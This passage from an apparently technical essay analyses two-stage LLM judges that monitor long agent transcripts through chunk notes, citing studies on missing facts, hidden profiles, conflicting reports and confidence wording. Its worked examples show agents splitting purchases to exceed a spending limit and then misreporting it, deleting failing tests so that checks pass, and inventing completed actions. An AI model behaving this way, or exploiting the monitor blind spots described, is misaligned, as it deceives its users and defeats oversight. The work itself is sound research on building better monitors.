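- A total or a repetition. One order of €270 is ordinary, and so is one click by a click farm. The chunk judge leaves out the amount because it matters only as part of a sum.
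- A claim contradicted by an earlier act. The agent's claim to have kept to the limit bears directly on the question, so it goes into the note. The receipts that refute it looked like bookkeeping to the judges who read them.
- Something that never happened. Suppose the user also asked the agent to check the chairs against a fire-safety standard, and it never did. There is no message to cite, and each chunk judge can reasonably assume that the check is in another chunk. The final judge can be sure only if all four notes record that their chunk contains no check.
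- Order and cause. Suppose the user approved the extra €40, but only after the second order. A note that "the user approved the spending" leaves out the timing. Or suppose the agent split the order because the shop asks for a manager's approval above €300. If that message is in chunk 2, the judge of chunk 3 sees a second order but not the reason for it.
- Gradual drift. The user wanted plain stacking chairs. The agent moves on to padded ones, then to ones with arms, and finally buys leather conference chairs. Each step is small, and a chunk judge can compare the agent's choice only with the one at the start of its chunk.
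- A reference to something named elsewhere. If the agent's second order is just "same again, please", the judge of chunk 3 can't tell what the agent bought or what it cost.

Early chunks seem to deserve particular care. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and reports that faults entered early, often before the step that human annotators had called decisive. In most runs, the record already contained evidence that could have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. The annotation relied on AI tools, so people need to confirm the exact pattern.

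Some of these facts need much less room in the notes than others. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2025) analyzes how much communication a task requires when each of several language-model agents holds one part of a text. Its framework covers LLM×MapReduce. Looking up a single value takes one message, however many agents there are, because only the agent that has the value needs to reply. Tracking a state that changes throughout the text takes a message from every agent, but the messages can be very short. For example, the agents can determine whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of 1s if each reports only whether the number in its own part is even or odd.

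Similarly, the final judge can calculate total spending if every chunk judge sends a subtotal. But someone has to ask the chunk judges for subtotals, as with the two smallest numbers in each chunk.

Chains of references are harder. Suppose the question is "Who is the boss of George's friend?", and one agent has the fact that George's friend is Mary while another has the fact that Mary's boss is Paula. The second agent can't identify its fact as relevant until it receives Mary's name. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore use a protocol in which a managing agent sends out a new question after each answer, so a chain of $k$ links takes about $k$ rounds. They prove that no protocol can follow the chain with substantially fewer messages. In their tests with Llama models, this protocol generally beat a majority vote, and its lead grew with the length of the chain.

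A two-stage judge has only one round, so to be safe, its chunk judges would have to write down every fact that might connect to a fact in another chunk.

### Missing facts and facts that the final judge fails to join

If notes 2 and 3 had each included the price of the order, €270, the final judge could have added the two prices and compared the sum with the limit. It might not have done so, because the agent's own report already contains an answer. It might also have mistaken the two similar notes for two mentions of one order, unless they included the order numbers.

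A more capable final judge could correct this failure, but it couldn't recover prices that no note contains. A designer can tell the two problems apart by giving the notes to a careful person and asking whether the notes are enough to answer the question.

Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, ran an experiment that separates them. The puzzle had 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards, each with one constraint, such as "the answer is neither K nor E." Each worker model saw a few cards and copied them into records. A program checked these records against the cards and pooled the records in a table, and a final model answered from the table.

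| Cards dealt to the workers | Decisive clues in the table | Trials in which the table settles the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 workers with 2 cards each | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| 3 workers with 4 cards each | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 4 workers with 4 cards each, no repeats | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The share of correct answers closely follows the share of trials in which the table determines the answer, apart from some lucky guesses. Nearly all of the loss came from missing clues rather than from a failure to combine them. A system built on Llama 3.1 8B with full coverage beat Llama 3.3 70B by 58 percentage points when the larger model made the same number of calls on partial sets of cards.

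The puzzle is easier than judging a transcript, however, because Han's workers copied short cards that were all relevant to the answer, whereas a chunk judge has to pick a few facts out of 50,000 tokens.

### Why the same notes must get the same verdict

Even a better final judge could not distinguish the chair run from an innocent version in which the chairs cost €80 each, the agent spends €480, and everything else stays the same. The four notes in the table would fit both runs word for word, so any final judge will get one of them wrong.

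In practice, a chunk judge doesn't write the same note every time, so the argument needs probabilities. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of notes that the innocent transcript produces, and $P_1$ the distribution that the guilty one produces. Let $A$ be the set of notes to which the final judge responds with "violation". Its recall is then $P_1(A)$ and its false-alarm rate is $P_0(A)$. If the two transcripts are equally likely, the probability of a wrong verdict is

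$$\tfrac{1}{2}P_0(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - P_1(A)\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - [P_1(A) - P_0(A)]\bigr).$$

The final judge can reduce its errors only by making $P_1(A) - P_0(A)$ larger. The largest value that this difference can take, for any choice of $A$, is the total variation distance between the two distributions, $\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$. It is 0 if both transcripts produce the same notes equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same notes. Therefore

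$$\text{error} \ge \frac{1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)}{2}.$$

Kandasamy, Jia and Yang (2024) prove this standard statistical result in their lecture notes, *Le Cam's Method*. Mazumdar (2016) states it as an equality for the best possible judge, which reaches the bound by flagging exactly the notes that are more likely to come from the guilty transcript.

For example, suppose the telling fact appears in the notes for 30% of bad cases and no good ones, and the notes are otherwise alike. The distance is 0.30, so the error is at least (1 − 0.30)/2 = 35%. The best final judge flags the notes that contain the fact. It raises no false alarms, but half of all cases are bad and it misses 70% of those.

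A final judge can have much higher recall than this and still be worse. If it also flags a random half of the uninformative notes, its recall rises from 30% to 65%, but its false-alarm rate rises from 0 to 50% and its error rises from 35% to 42.5%.

The 35% applies only when good and bad runs are equally common. If one run in a hundred is bad, a judge that clears every run is wrong only 1% of the time. But recall minus the false-alarm rate can't exceed the total variation distance, however rare bad runs are.

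We also can't rely on the final judge to notice that its notes don't contain enough information to decide. For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built 108 pairs of simulated runs in which an agent picks a wrong reference at some step and later updates the wrong record because of it. The fault begins at a different step in each run of a pair, but the logs are identical if the wrong choice is hidden.

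Five frontier models received logs of this kind and were told to abstain if the evidence did not point to a single origin. On 72 pairs whose logs still contained plenty of other detail, Claude Opus 5 named one origin 12.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.4%, GPT-5.5 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max every time. All five abstained when the logs were nearly bare, so the surrounding detail seems to make models more likely to name an origin. Telling the models to rule out other origins before answering reduced Opus 5's rate to zero and lowered the rates of both GPT models, but made no difference to the other two.

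The missing choice mattered only for finding the step where the failure began, which none of the five models ever did without it. All five could still recognise the type of failure to some extent, so notes can be good enough to answer one question but useless for another.

### Paired discrimination

Since recall can rise without better detection, a test needs to subtract the flags a judge would have raised anyway. In *trajectory-judge*, Hadi Mohammadi does this by planting faults in clean runs. A script handles refund requests at a simulated support desk without mistakes. A program then changes one step, for instance by skipping the eligibility check before a refund, and replays the run. Every faulty run therefore has an otherwise identical clean version.

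Let $\tau_i$ be a faulty run and $\tau_i^0$ its clean parent, and let $\hat{y}$ be 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 if it doesn't. Paired discrimination over $n$ faults is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\hat{y}(\tau_i) - \hat{y}(\tau_i^0)\bigr],$$

or the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their clean parents that it flags. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags everything scores 0.

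Four of the six fault types leave the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge based on Qwen2.5 14B that read only the customer's request and the reply still had a recall of 34% to 76% on these types. It can't have detected the faults, because its input was identical to that of the clean parent run, and its paired discrimination was zero on all four types. Its recall reflected only how often it flagged clean runs. The types with the highest recall occur only in runs that end in a refund, and the judge flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended that way. Mohammadi repeated the test in October with the same model and prompt but newer serving software. Recall on these types fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was again zero.

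The same model did far better when it could read every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs, though with so few clean runs the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. The instructions also mattered. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on these faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

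Even the step-checking judge was poor at comparing the agent's claims with its actions. In one fault type, the agent's reply includes an invented claim, such as having cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the run. The judge flagged one of the four invented sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs. It could see every step of these runs, which were only about six steps long. The judge of chunk 4 in the chair run is much less able to question the agent's report.

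A designer can test a two-stage judge in the same way by planting a fault across two chunks. The innocent chair run, at €80 a chair, is the clean parent. Changing the price to €90 in both receipts creates the violation and leaves chunks 1 and 4 unchanged. The designer runs the complete judge many times on each version and records how often the notes contain the limit and both prices, and the paired discrimination of the final verdict.

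Suppose all three facts enter the notes in 30% of trials on the faulty run, and paired discrimination is 0.25 with no false alarms. Missing facts then explain most of the failure, and the final judge missed about a sixth of the violations it could have found from its notes. The test should use many different limits and prices, so that a price of €90 doesn't by itself indicate a violation. It also needs a control version with the limit and both orders in one chunk, because if a chunk judge misses the violation there, splitting didn't cause the miss.

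Repeated trials also show whether asking for several sets of notes would help. If a fact appears in one set 30% of the time and the sets are independent, it will appear in at least one of five sets 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% of the time. But a model may leave out the same thing every time. Mohammadi took three samples from the step-checking judge and used the majority verdict, which missed 42 of the invented promises. In 32 of those cases, none of the three samples flagged the run.

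### Hidden profiles in groups of people

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in committees since the 1980s. In what they call a hidden profile, every member of a group knows some of the facts, and the facts they all know favour the wrong option. The group can find the right option only by combining what individual members know.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. When all four members read the complete profiles, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the members together had the complete profile and the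 instructions warned them that their information might differ.

Discussion did not solve the problem in the groups with split information. Individual support for A fell slightly afterward, and all seven that chose A had at least two members who had preferred A from the start. After the discussion, members also remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which everyone had read beforehand.

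Stasser and Titus explain this partly by sampling. Members mention only some of what they know, so a fact that four people know has four chances of coming up. If each person has a 0.3 probability of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76% of the time, and a fact known to one person comes up 30% of the time. Most facts in a transcript are like the fact known to one person, because they appear in a single chunk and only one chunk judge can report them.

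Han cites a later meta-analysis of 65 studies that confirmed the effect. Groups spent much more of their discussion on shared facts than on unique ones, and solved hidden profiles far less often than groups with complete information. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), human groups repeated shared facts about half as often when a language model facilitated the discussion at the level of individual members.

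### Hidden profiles in groups of models

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a benchmark of 65 such tasks, HiddenBench, and tested 15 models on it. Groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time when the facts were split among them, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts.

In one task, four agents have to choose where to evacuate people. One knows that the river is just below the level of a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they mean it could flood.

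Li and colleagues then changed how the agents shared their facts, using 18 of the tasks:

| What the group does | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A "secretary" agent also summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two useful facts and a reason to doubt the favourite, then all weigh the evidence | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent states everything it knows in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

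Once agents had shared all the facts, both models could nearly always combine them. The difficulty was getting agents to state facts whose importance they couldn't see. The secretary helped less than full disclosure because its summary couldn't include facts that nobody had stated. Discussion also helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by 35 points with three agents but by less than one point with seven, although the larger groups worked on different tasks.

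Although these results might suggest it, it is risky for chunk judges to give priority to facts that no other chunk contains, as Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) show in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*. Their final model receives only a short memory of a discussion, much as a final judge receives only notes. Keeping the rarest facts worked very well on HiddenBench, because that benchmark gives each useful fact to a single agent. So they built 480 new tasks in which useful and misleading facts are each sometimes rare and sometimes shared. With Qwen2.5-7B and a memory cut to about 60% of full length, keeping the rarest facts gave 64.0% accuracy, compared with 64.5% for keeping facts at random.

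Keeping the facts most relevant to the question did better on average, at 72.6%. But when the useful facts were rare and the misleading ones were shared, it did 20 to 32 points worse than keeping the rarest facts, because misleading facts are also relevant. For example, the agent's claim to have kept to the €500 limit is highly relevant, and an accurate note about it helped produce the wrong verdict.

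The final model also gave extra weight to facts whose labels showed that many agents held them. Removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points on tasks where the useful facts were rare and the misleading ones were shared, even when the memory contained every fact. Similarly, if an agent repeats a false claim in all four chunks, the claim may appear in all four notes, and the final judge may give it extra weight.

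Unlike the agents in all these groups, chunk judges can't talk to each other. They therefore never hear a majority opinion that might lead them to hold back a fact. But the judge of chunk 2 also can't learn from the judge of chunk 1 that there is a spending limit, or answer a question about prices. A two-stage judge most resembles the groups in which every agent states everything in the first round. However, each evacuation agent had only eight short facts to state, while a chunk judge with a 500-token note has to leave out 99% of what it reads.

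## Contradictory and overconfident chunk reports

Even when the notes include the relevant facts, they may conflict. One chunk judge may write that the tests failed and another that they passed, or one may report a problem while the other 39 find nothing wrong. The final judge has to decide which notes to believe without being able to check the transcript.

### Three causes of a contradiction

Suppose an agent has to repair a payment module that comes with 48 tests, and the question is whether the module passed its tests at the end. The note on chunk 3 reads "the tests failed". The note on chunk 6 reads "the tests passed". Fuller notes would reveal which of three very different runs lies behind these two sentences:

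| What happened | Note on chunk 3 | Note on chunk 6 | What the final judge can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state changed | Test run in M130: "3 failed, 45 passed". | The agent edited the module in M271. Test run in M288: "48 passed". | The module passed. |
| One report is wrong | Test run in M130: "3 failed, 45 passed". | In M288 the agent wrote "all tests should pass now". No test run in this chunk. | The last known result is a failure. |
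| One judge lacked context | Test run in M130: "3 failed, 45 passed". | Test run in M288: "45 passed". | Three tests have disappeared. |

In the last run, the agent deleted the three failing tests in chunk 5. The judge of chunk 6 correctly described a clean test report, but its input didn't show that there had previously been 48 tests.

Message numbers give the order of events, so the final judge can rely on the later result if the question is about the end of the run, or on the earlier one if the question is whether the agent ever had failing code. The quotations distinguish a test result from the agent's promise of one, and the exact counts show that tests are missing. Stated confidence would add little, because the judge of chunk 6 could reasonably be confident in both the first and last rows.

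Message order can mislead when an agent does several things at once. A test run started in the background before the edit in M271 may print its failures after the edit, so a note on the run should also include its start time.

Because the chunks don't overlap, two chunk judges never give conflicting readings of the same message. Most research on disagreement covers a different case, in which several models answer one question from the same evidence and a vote makes some sense. In a two-stage judge, 39 reports of "no fault" are hardly evidence against a fortieth that reports a fault, because those 39 judges never saw the passage in question.

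*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on wrong reports from agent transcripts. Open-weight models judged agents step by step on customer-support and data-science tasks, and three data scientists checked 1,131 of the resulting flags. The data scientists found 555 (49%) correct in both location and explanation. Another 289 (26%) pointed to a real error but explained it badly, and 287 (25%) should not have been raised.

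The badly explained flags are a particular problem for a final judge that reads only notes. The judge may recognize that the explanation is wrong and dismiss a real fault, or accept the explanation and report the wrong fault.

Some of the unwarranted flags probably came from missing context, because the judges saw only the steps up to the one they were judging, while the data scientists saw the whole run. In one example, a judge flagged a reasonable intermediate step too early. Pisupati and colleagues don't report how many of the 287 came from missing context. Careless reading also contributed, since GPT-OSS-120B's share of unwarranted flags was 41% at low reasoning effort and 16% at high effort. The data scientists did not review runs without flags, so the results don't show how many errors the judges missed.

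### One alarm from forty chunks

Three quarters of the flags in *Counsel* pointed to real errors, but the agents there made many errors. When errors are rare, most flags are false even if the chunk judges are good.

Take a transcript with 40 chunks and a prior probability of 5% that exactly one of them contains a real fault. Each chunk judge flags a faulty chunk 80% of the time and a faultless one 2% of the time, and the judges' errors are independent. The chance that a faultless transcript raises at least one alarm is

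$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 55\%.$$

Scout's default "or" would therefore find a fault in more than half of all faultless transcripts. A final judge can do better, but not by much if all it knows is that one judge raised an alarm. The probability of exactly one alarm is

$$40 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{39} \approx 0.364$$

for a faultless transcript, and

$$0.8 \times 0.98^{39} + 0.2 \times 39 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{38} \approx 0.364 + 0.072 = 0.436$$

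for a faulty one. The first term covers a correct alarm, and the second a missed fault with a false alarm somewhere else. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a fault after a lone alarm:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.436}{0.05 \times 0.436 + 0.95 \times 0.364} \approx 5.9\%.$$

So the alarm raises the probability of a fault from 5% to only about 6%. About one percentage point of that 6% is the chance that the fault is in a different chunk, whose judge missed it. Having no alarms is much more informative, since it lowers the probability to about 1%. Two alarms raise it to about 10%, and three to about 14%.

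The final judge needs the note to include details that true alarms usually have and false alarms usually lack. The note "The agent behaved suspiciously around the archive" contains no such detail. If the note is instead "In M412 the agent ran rm -rf /project/archive", a program can check whether M412 contains that command, and the final judge can look for permission in the other notes.

Suppose such a check confirms 90% of true alarms and 10% of false ones. The chance of a fault is then 33% if a lone alarm passes the check and less than 2% if it fails. If the check confirmed only 1% of false alarms, the chance after a confirmed lone alarm would be 83%. By comparison, if chunk judges report certainty in 90% of true alarms and 80% of false ones, a lone alarm reported as certain means a 6.5% chance of a fault, barely more than an alarm with no stated confidence.

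Looking up a quotation catches invented evidence but not every mistake. For example, the command may really be in M412, but the user may have approved it in a chunk whose judge didn't note the approval.

### When all the chunk judges are the same model

The calculation assumes independent errors, which is doubtful when one model reads every chunk. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues point out that language-model agents often share training data, biases from alignment training and cues in their prompts. The agents can therefore agree on a wrong answer for the same bad reason.

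Suppose 90% of transcripts have a false-alarm rate of 1% per chunk. The other 10% contain something harmless that the model tends to misread, such as a routine clean-up script, which raises their rate to 11%. The average is still 2%, but the alarms are now clustered, so only about 40% of faultless transcripts raise any. A single alarm is therefore slightly better evidence of a fault than it would be if errors were independent, and it raises the probability of one to about 10%. Eight alarms raise it to only 8%, compared with 30% if errors were independent, because the most likely explanation for that many is something harmless like the clean-up script.

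A final judge that counts alarms would reach the opposite of the correct conclusion here. It would do better to check whether the eight notes describe different problems or all describe the same one.

Shared errors also limit the value of a second reading. If a second judge rereads the flagged chunk, makes independent errors and also flags it, the probability of a fault rises from 6% to 68%. But if the second judge is the same model and repeats its flag nine times in ten whether the flag was right or wrong, the probability stays at 6%. A different model, or at least a different prompt, is better for the second reading.

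### LongAgent: disagreeing members exchange chunks

Two systems that answer questions about documents have well-described procedures for settling disagreements. Neither was built to judge transcripts, so their scores are only a rough guide to performance on that task.

Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2024), in *LongAgent*, split texts of up to 128,000 tokens among copies of LLaMA2-7B, a small model with a context window of about 4,000 tokens. A leader model sends the copies questions and collects their answers. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a copy usually answers correctly if its chunk contains the answer. If the chunk doesn't, the copy often invents an answer, even after training on examples where it should decline.

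A disagreement is therefore often between a member that found the answer and others that made one up. The leader sets aside the members that declined to answer, and the program groups the rest by answer. It picks one member from each of two groups, joins their chunks and asks the question again. If the new answer matches one group's answer, it drops the other group. It repeats this until one answer remains.

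In one worked example, the question is where a man called Sander published an article about racial preferences in law schools. Twenty-two members answered the Wall Street Journal, and one correctly answered the Yale Law Journal. When a member read the Yale chunk together with a chunk from the larger group, it answered the Yale Law Journal, and this answer prevailed. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer. The example also illustrates shared errors, since 22 members invented the same answer.

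The exchange raised accuracy by 18.9 points on average, and by more on longer texts, where more members invent answers. Training the members to decline more often was less satisfactory. It raised the share of correct refusals from 51.0% to 78.6%, but accuracy on questions the chunk could answer fell from 83.3% to 78.3%.

When one randomly chosen member represents its whole group, the method can reject a right answer. If 21 members guessed the answer and one read it, the program will probably pick a guesser, and the group may lose.

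For a transcript judge, the exchange would work well if the state changed or a judge misread its chunk, because one reader would see both passages in order. The exchange is less reliable when the explanation is in a third chunk. In the payment example, the judges of chunks 3 and 6 disagree, but the agent deleted the tests in chunk 5, whose judge isn't part of the disagreement. A reader of chunks 3 and 6 might notice that the number of tests fell from 48 to 45, but wouldn't learn why.

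### MADAM-RAG: a debate before the final answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, MADAM-RAG, that lets the readers respond to each other instead. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents found by a search. MADAM-RAG gives each document to a separate agent, which answers from that document alone. An aggregator model reads all the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation. The agents then see the joint answer and explanation and may revise their own answers. This repeats for up to three rounds, or until no agent changes its answer.

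Some disagreements are legitimate. If a system is asked when Michael Jordan was born, one document may give 1963 for the basketball player and another 1956 for the professor. The system should report both dates, since both are right, and reject a third document's false date of 1998. The final judge has a similar task when it must keep two test results from different times and reject a mistaken one.

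Wang and colleagues built a test set, RAMDocs, with this mixture. It has 500 questions with 2.2 valid answers each on average. Of the 5.5 documents per question, 3.8 support a valid answer, and the other 1.7 are irrelevant or contain a planted error. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. They also used FaithEval, where the documents conflict but only one answer is right. The table compares MADAM-RAG with a single prompt that contains all the documents:

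| Model | FaithEval, single prompt | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs, single prompt | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3 | 43.1 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5 | 57.7 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0 | 38.5 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

Separate readers helped a great deal when there was one right answer, but much less when the system also had to recognise that two answers were both valid. The best score on RAMDocs is only about a third.

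Most of the gain on FaithEval came without debate. With Llama, the rounds after the first added 5.3 points, so one round of separate reading followed by an aggregator, essentially a two-stage judge, scored about 38.

The single prompt's performance fell by 46% as Wang and colleagues added up to three documents with the same planted error to questions with two valid answers. MADAM-RAG's performance also fell but stayed higher.

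Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, later got less favourable results after rebuilding MADAM-RAG with GPT-5-mini and giving it ten documents per question. Even without planted errors, the system answered only 56.6% of questions correctly and gave no definite answer to 41.4%. A single prompt with the same documents got 92.0% right. Korn's agents read each other's raw answers, whereas agents in the published design read the aggregator's summary, and this may explain part of the gap. The result still shows a risk that an aggregator will respond to disagreement by refusing to decide.

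Korn then added one plainly written false document. On questions that MADAM-RAG had answered correctly, it switched to the false answer 44.7% of the time when the search returned that document. The single prompt switched 49.3% of the time. An agent that could run further searches switched only 14.9% of the time, which suggests that access to more evidence helps more than discussion of the same evidence.

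### Following the majority and overruling it

A final judge can fail in two opposite ways when most of its reports agree. It can follow a wrong majority, or overrule a right one. Yang and colleagues measured both, mainly on mathematics problems that small models had attempted several times:

| Share of cases decided correctly | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (AMC) |
|---|---|---|
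| Majority wrong, ordinary judge | 6.7% | 72.7% |
| Majority wrong, judge compares the point of disagreement | 65.4% | 81.8% |
| Majority right, ordinary judge | 89.6% | 83.3% |
| Majority right, judge compares the point of disagreement | 97.3% | 91.7% |

On school problems, the ordinary judge almost never chose the correct answer when only a minority supported it, and it overruled the majority in about a tenth of the cases where the majority was right. Overall, it did no better than counting votes.

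The better method, AgentAuditor, compares the attempts step by step and finds where they diverge. The judge then sees the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, and chooses a branch. Yang and colleagues also trained this judge on examples where popularity was misleading, so the comparison may not explain all of the improvement.

Chunk notes don't share a line of reasoning in this way, but a final judge could still compare notes at the point where they conflict. In the payment example, it would compare the outputs of the two test runs and ignore the rest of both notes as a distraction. This would also help with the preference for longer notes that Behavior Judge sometimes seemed to show.

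Larger models seem less easily swayed by a majority. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), each model saw answers from seven peers. When no peer gave the right answer, models with up to 4 billion parameters went along with the wrong one 27.8% of the time, and models with at least 27 billion did so 7.1% of the time. When two peers gave the right answer, the rates were 25.2% and 4.3%. The small models mostly stopped conforming only when about half of their peers gave the right answer.

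A bigger model doesn't remove the problem in longer discussions. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that a moderator with the final say drifted towards the majority over repeated rounds, even when a correct expert opposed the majority and even when the moderator had initially disagreed with it. They found similar deference to agents labelled as authorities. In two-stage judging, the final judge reads the notes once, so it has fewer chances to drift, but labelling one chunk judge as the senior reviewer would probably be a mistake.

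Giving the judge access to the source doesn't fully solve the problem either. Hu, He and colleagues found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) that a judge with both the original posts and five analysts' reports still accepted more than half of the rumours that the posts did not establish.

### How judges react to doubt and certainty

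A final judge could settle many conflicts between notes by believing the more confident one, but only if confident notes were usually right and the judge responded sensibly to wording. There is evidence that judges don't respond sensibly to wording.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark that adds phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" to answers without changing their content. In one part, the judge has a reference answer and only has to decide whether the given answer matches it, so the phrase should make no difference. The table shows how often three of the five judges accepted correct answers from GPT-4:

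| Judge | Plain wording | Sure wording | Unsure wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Most judges penalised doubt, sometimes severely, but did not reward sure wording over plain wording. GPT-4 Turbo did not penalise doubt. In a smaller test, human judges were equally accurate with plain and sure wording (87.3%) and almost as accurate with unsure wording (87.0%).

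A final judge is probably most likely to be misled by a note that makes a false claim without hedging. It may believe "The agent deleted the folder" over "the agent may only have moved the folder, because the output is cut off", even if the judge that wrote the second note read more carefully.

In another part of EMBER, the judge has to pick the correct one of two answers, which is closer to settling a conflict between notes. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both answers used plain wording and 88.3% when only the correct answer sounded unsure. For Llama 3 8B, the same change lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 46.8%. In a related comparison, Llama 3 70B preferred a stronger model's answers to a weaker model's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after phrases of doubt were added to the stronger model's answers.

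These results should be applied to chunk notes with some caution. EMBER's phrases were unrelated to whether an answer was right, but a chunk judge may hedge for a good reason. In that case the final judge should discount the note somewhat, and EMBER can't show by how much. The benchmark also covers question answering and instruction following, uses models from 2024 or earlier, and tests phrases instead of numbers.

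Numerical confidence scores also have problems. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They compared the probability a model writes as its confidence with the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. For the second measure, they kept the answers fixed and changed only the text before them. The average was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it.

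The change also affected which answers looked most reliable. A right answer had a higher word probability than a wrong one 57% of the time with the bare question and 76% of the time with the original prompt, where 50% is chance. The figure for stated confidence on the same answers was 70%, so it looked better than word probability measured with the bare question but worse than word probability measured with the original prompt.

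Stated confidence did worse on answers that Kim and Kang supplied themselves. It barely separated a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, changed with the way a correct answer was written, and favoured the model's own wrong answers. A final judge most needs help with plausible wrong claims. This evidence also comes from question answering, but it would be risky to assume that a chunk judge's "90% sure" means the same thing after somebody rewrites its prompt.

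### Passing confidence on or withholding it

There is a good case for marking uncertainty in the notes the final judge reads. Otherwise, a guess based on a truncated tool result looks the same as a finding based on a complete one. LLM×MapReduce also did slightly better with its shared confidence scale than without it. A chunk judge may also be able to state exactly why a note is uncertain, for instance because the agent refers to an approval that is not in the chunk.

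The case for withholding the chunk judges' confidence scores is that the final judge may rely on them instead of the evidence. Scores are short and easy to compare, but the final judge can't check them against the other notes. If the chunk judges are all the same model, they may make the same mistake with equal confidence. If the final judge penalises doubt too heavily, the most careful chunk judge has the least influence.

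It seems best to give the final judge the reason for a chunk judge's doubt but not the confidence score. "The output in M288 is cut off after 45 tests" gives the final judge something to look for in other notes, but "confidence: 3 out of 5" doesn't. The program can keep the score and use it to choose which chunks to read again.

A label for the type of evidence may be more useful than either. In the payment example, a note could mark "48 passed" as tool output, "all tests should pass now" as the agent's claim and "the agent probably fixed the bug" as the chunk judge's inference. In a loosely similar database study, *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method*, Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues (2026) ranked conflicting entries by whether someone had measured or inferred them. On two datasets, this beat ranking by stated confidence by 63 and 93 percentage points. However, they had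 deliberately given the false entries the highest confidence, so the margins are weak evidence about ordinary errors. The labels also came from independent information about each source, while a chunk judge would have to assign its own labels and could mistake a claim for a tool result.

A designer should check the chunk judges' confidence scores on transcripts with known faults before passing the scores to the final judge. If notes marked 90% are right 60% of the time, the final judge is better off without the scores. The designer must repeat the check whenever the model or the prompt changes.

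A designer could also easily test how confidence scores affect the final judge by running it on three versions of the same notes, one with the real scores, one with no scores, and one with the scores shuffled among the notes. If the final judge is correct no more often with the real scores than without them, the scores aren't helping. If shuffling the scores changes many verdicts, the final judge is relying on the scores more than on the evidence. None of the studies of confidence described here ran this test on agent transcripts.

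## Giving the final judge source passages with the notes

A final judge could settle many conflicts between notes by reading the disputed lines of the transcript. There is very little evidence on how well this works for judging, but researchers who summarise very long texts have faced a similar problem since 2021, because they also merge short summaries from models that each read one part.

### Early book summaries

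Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so its scores are out of date. But some of its errors came from how the task was divided, and a better model could still make them.

The program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and usually needed two more rounds to cover the whole book. After the first round, it never saw the book's text. It also saw as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

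People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries. A second model learned from these choices to predict which summary people would prefer, and its predictions served as the reward in reinforcement learning. Reading a book took a person more than 12 hours, so the raters checked each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the first level, that text consisted of earlier summaries, so a summary that repeated an earlier mistake could still get a high rating. Wu and colleagues considered letting raters consult the original when the summaries were confusing, but left this for later work.

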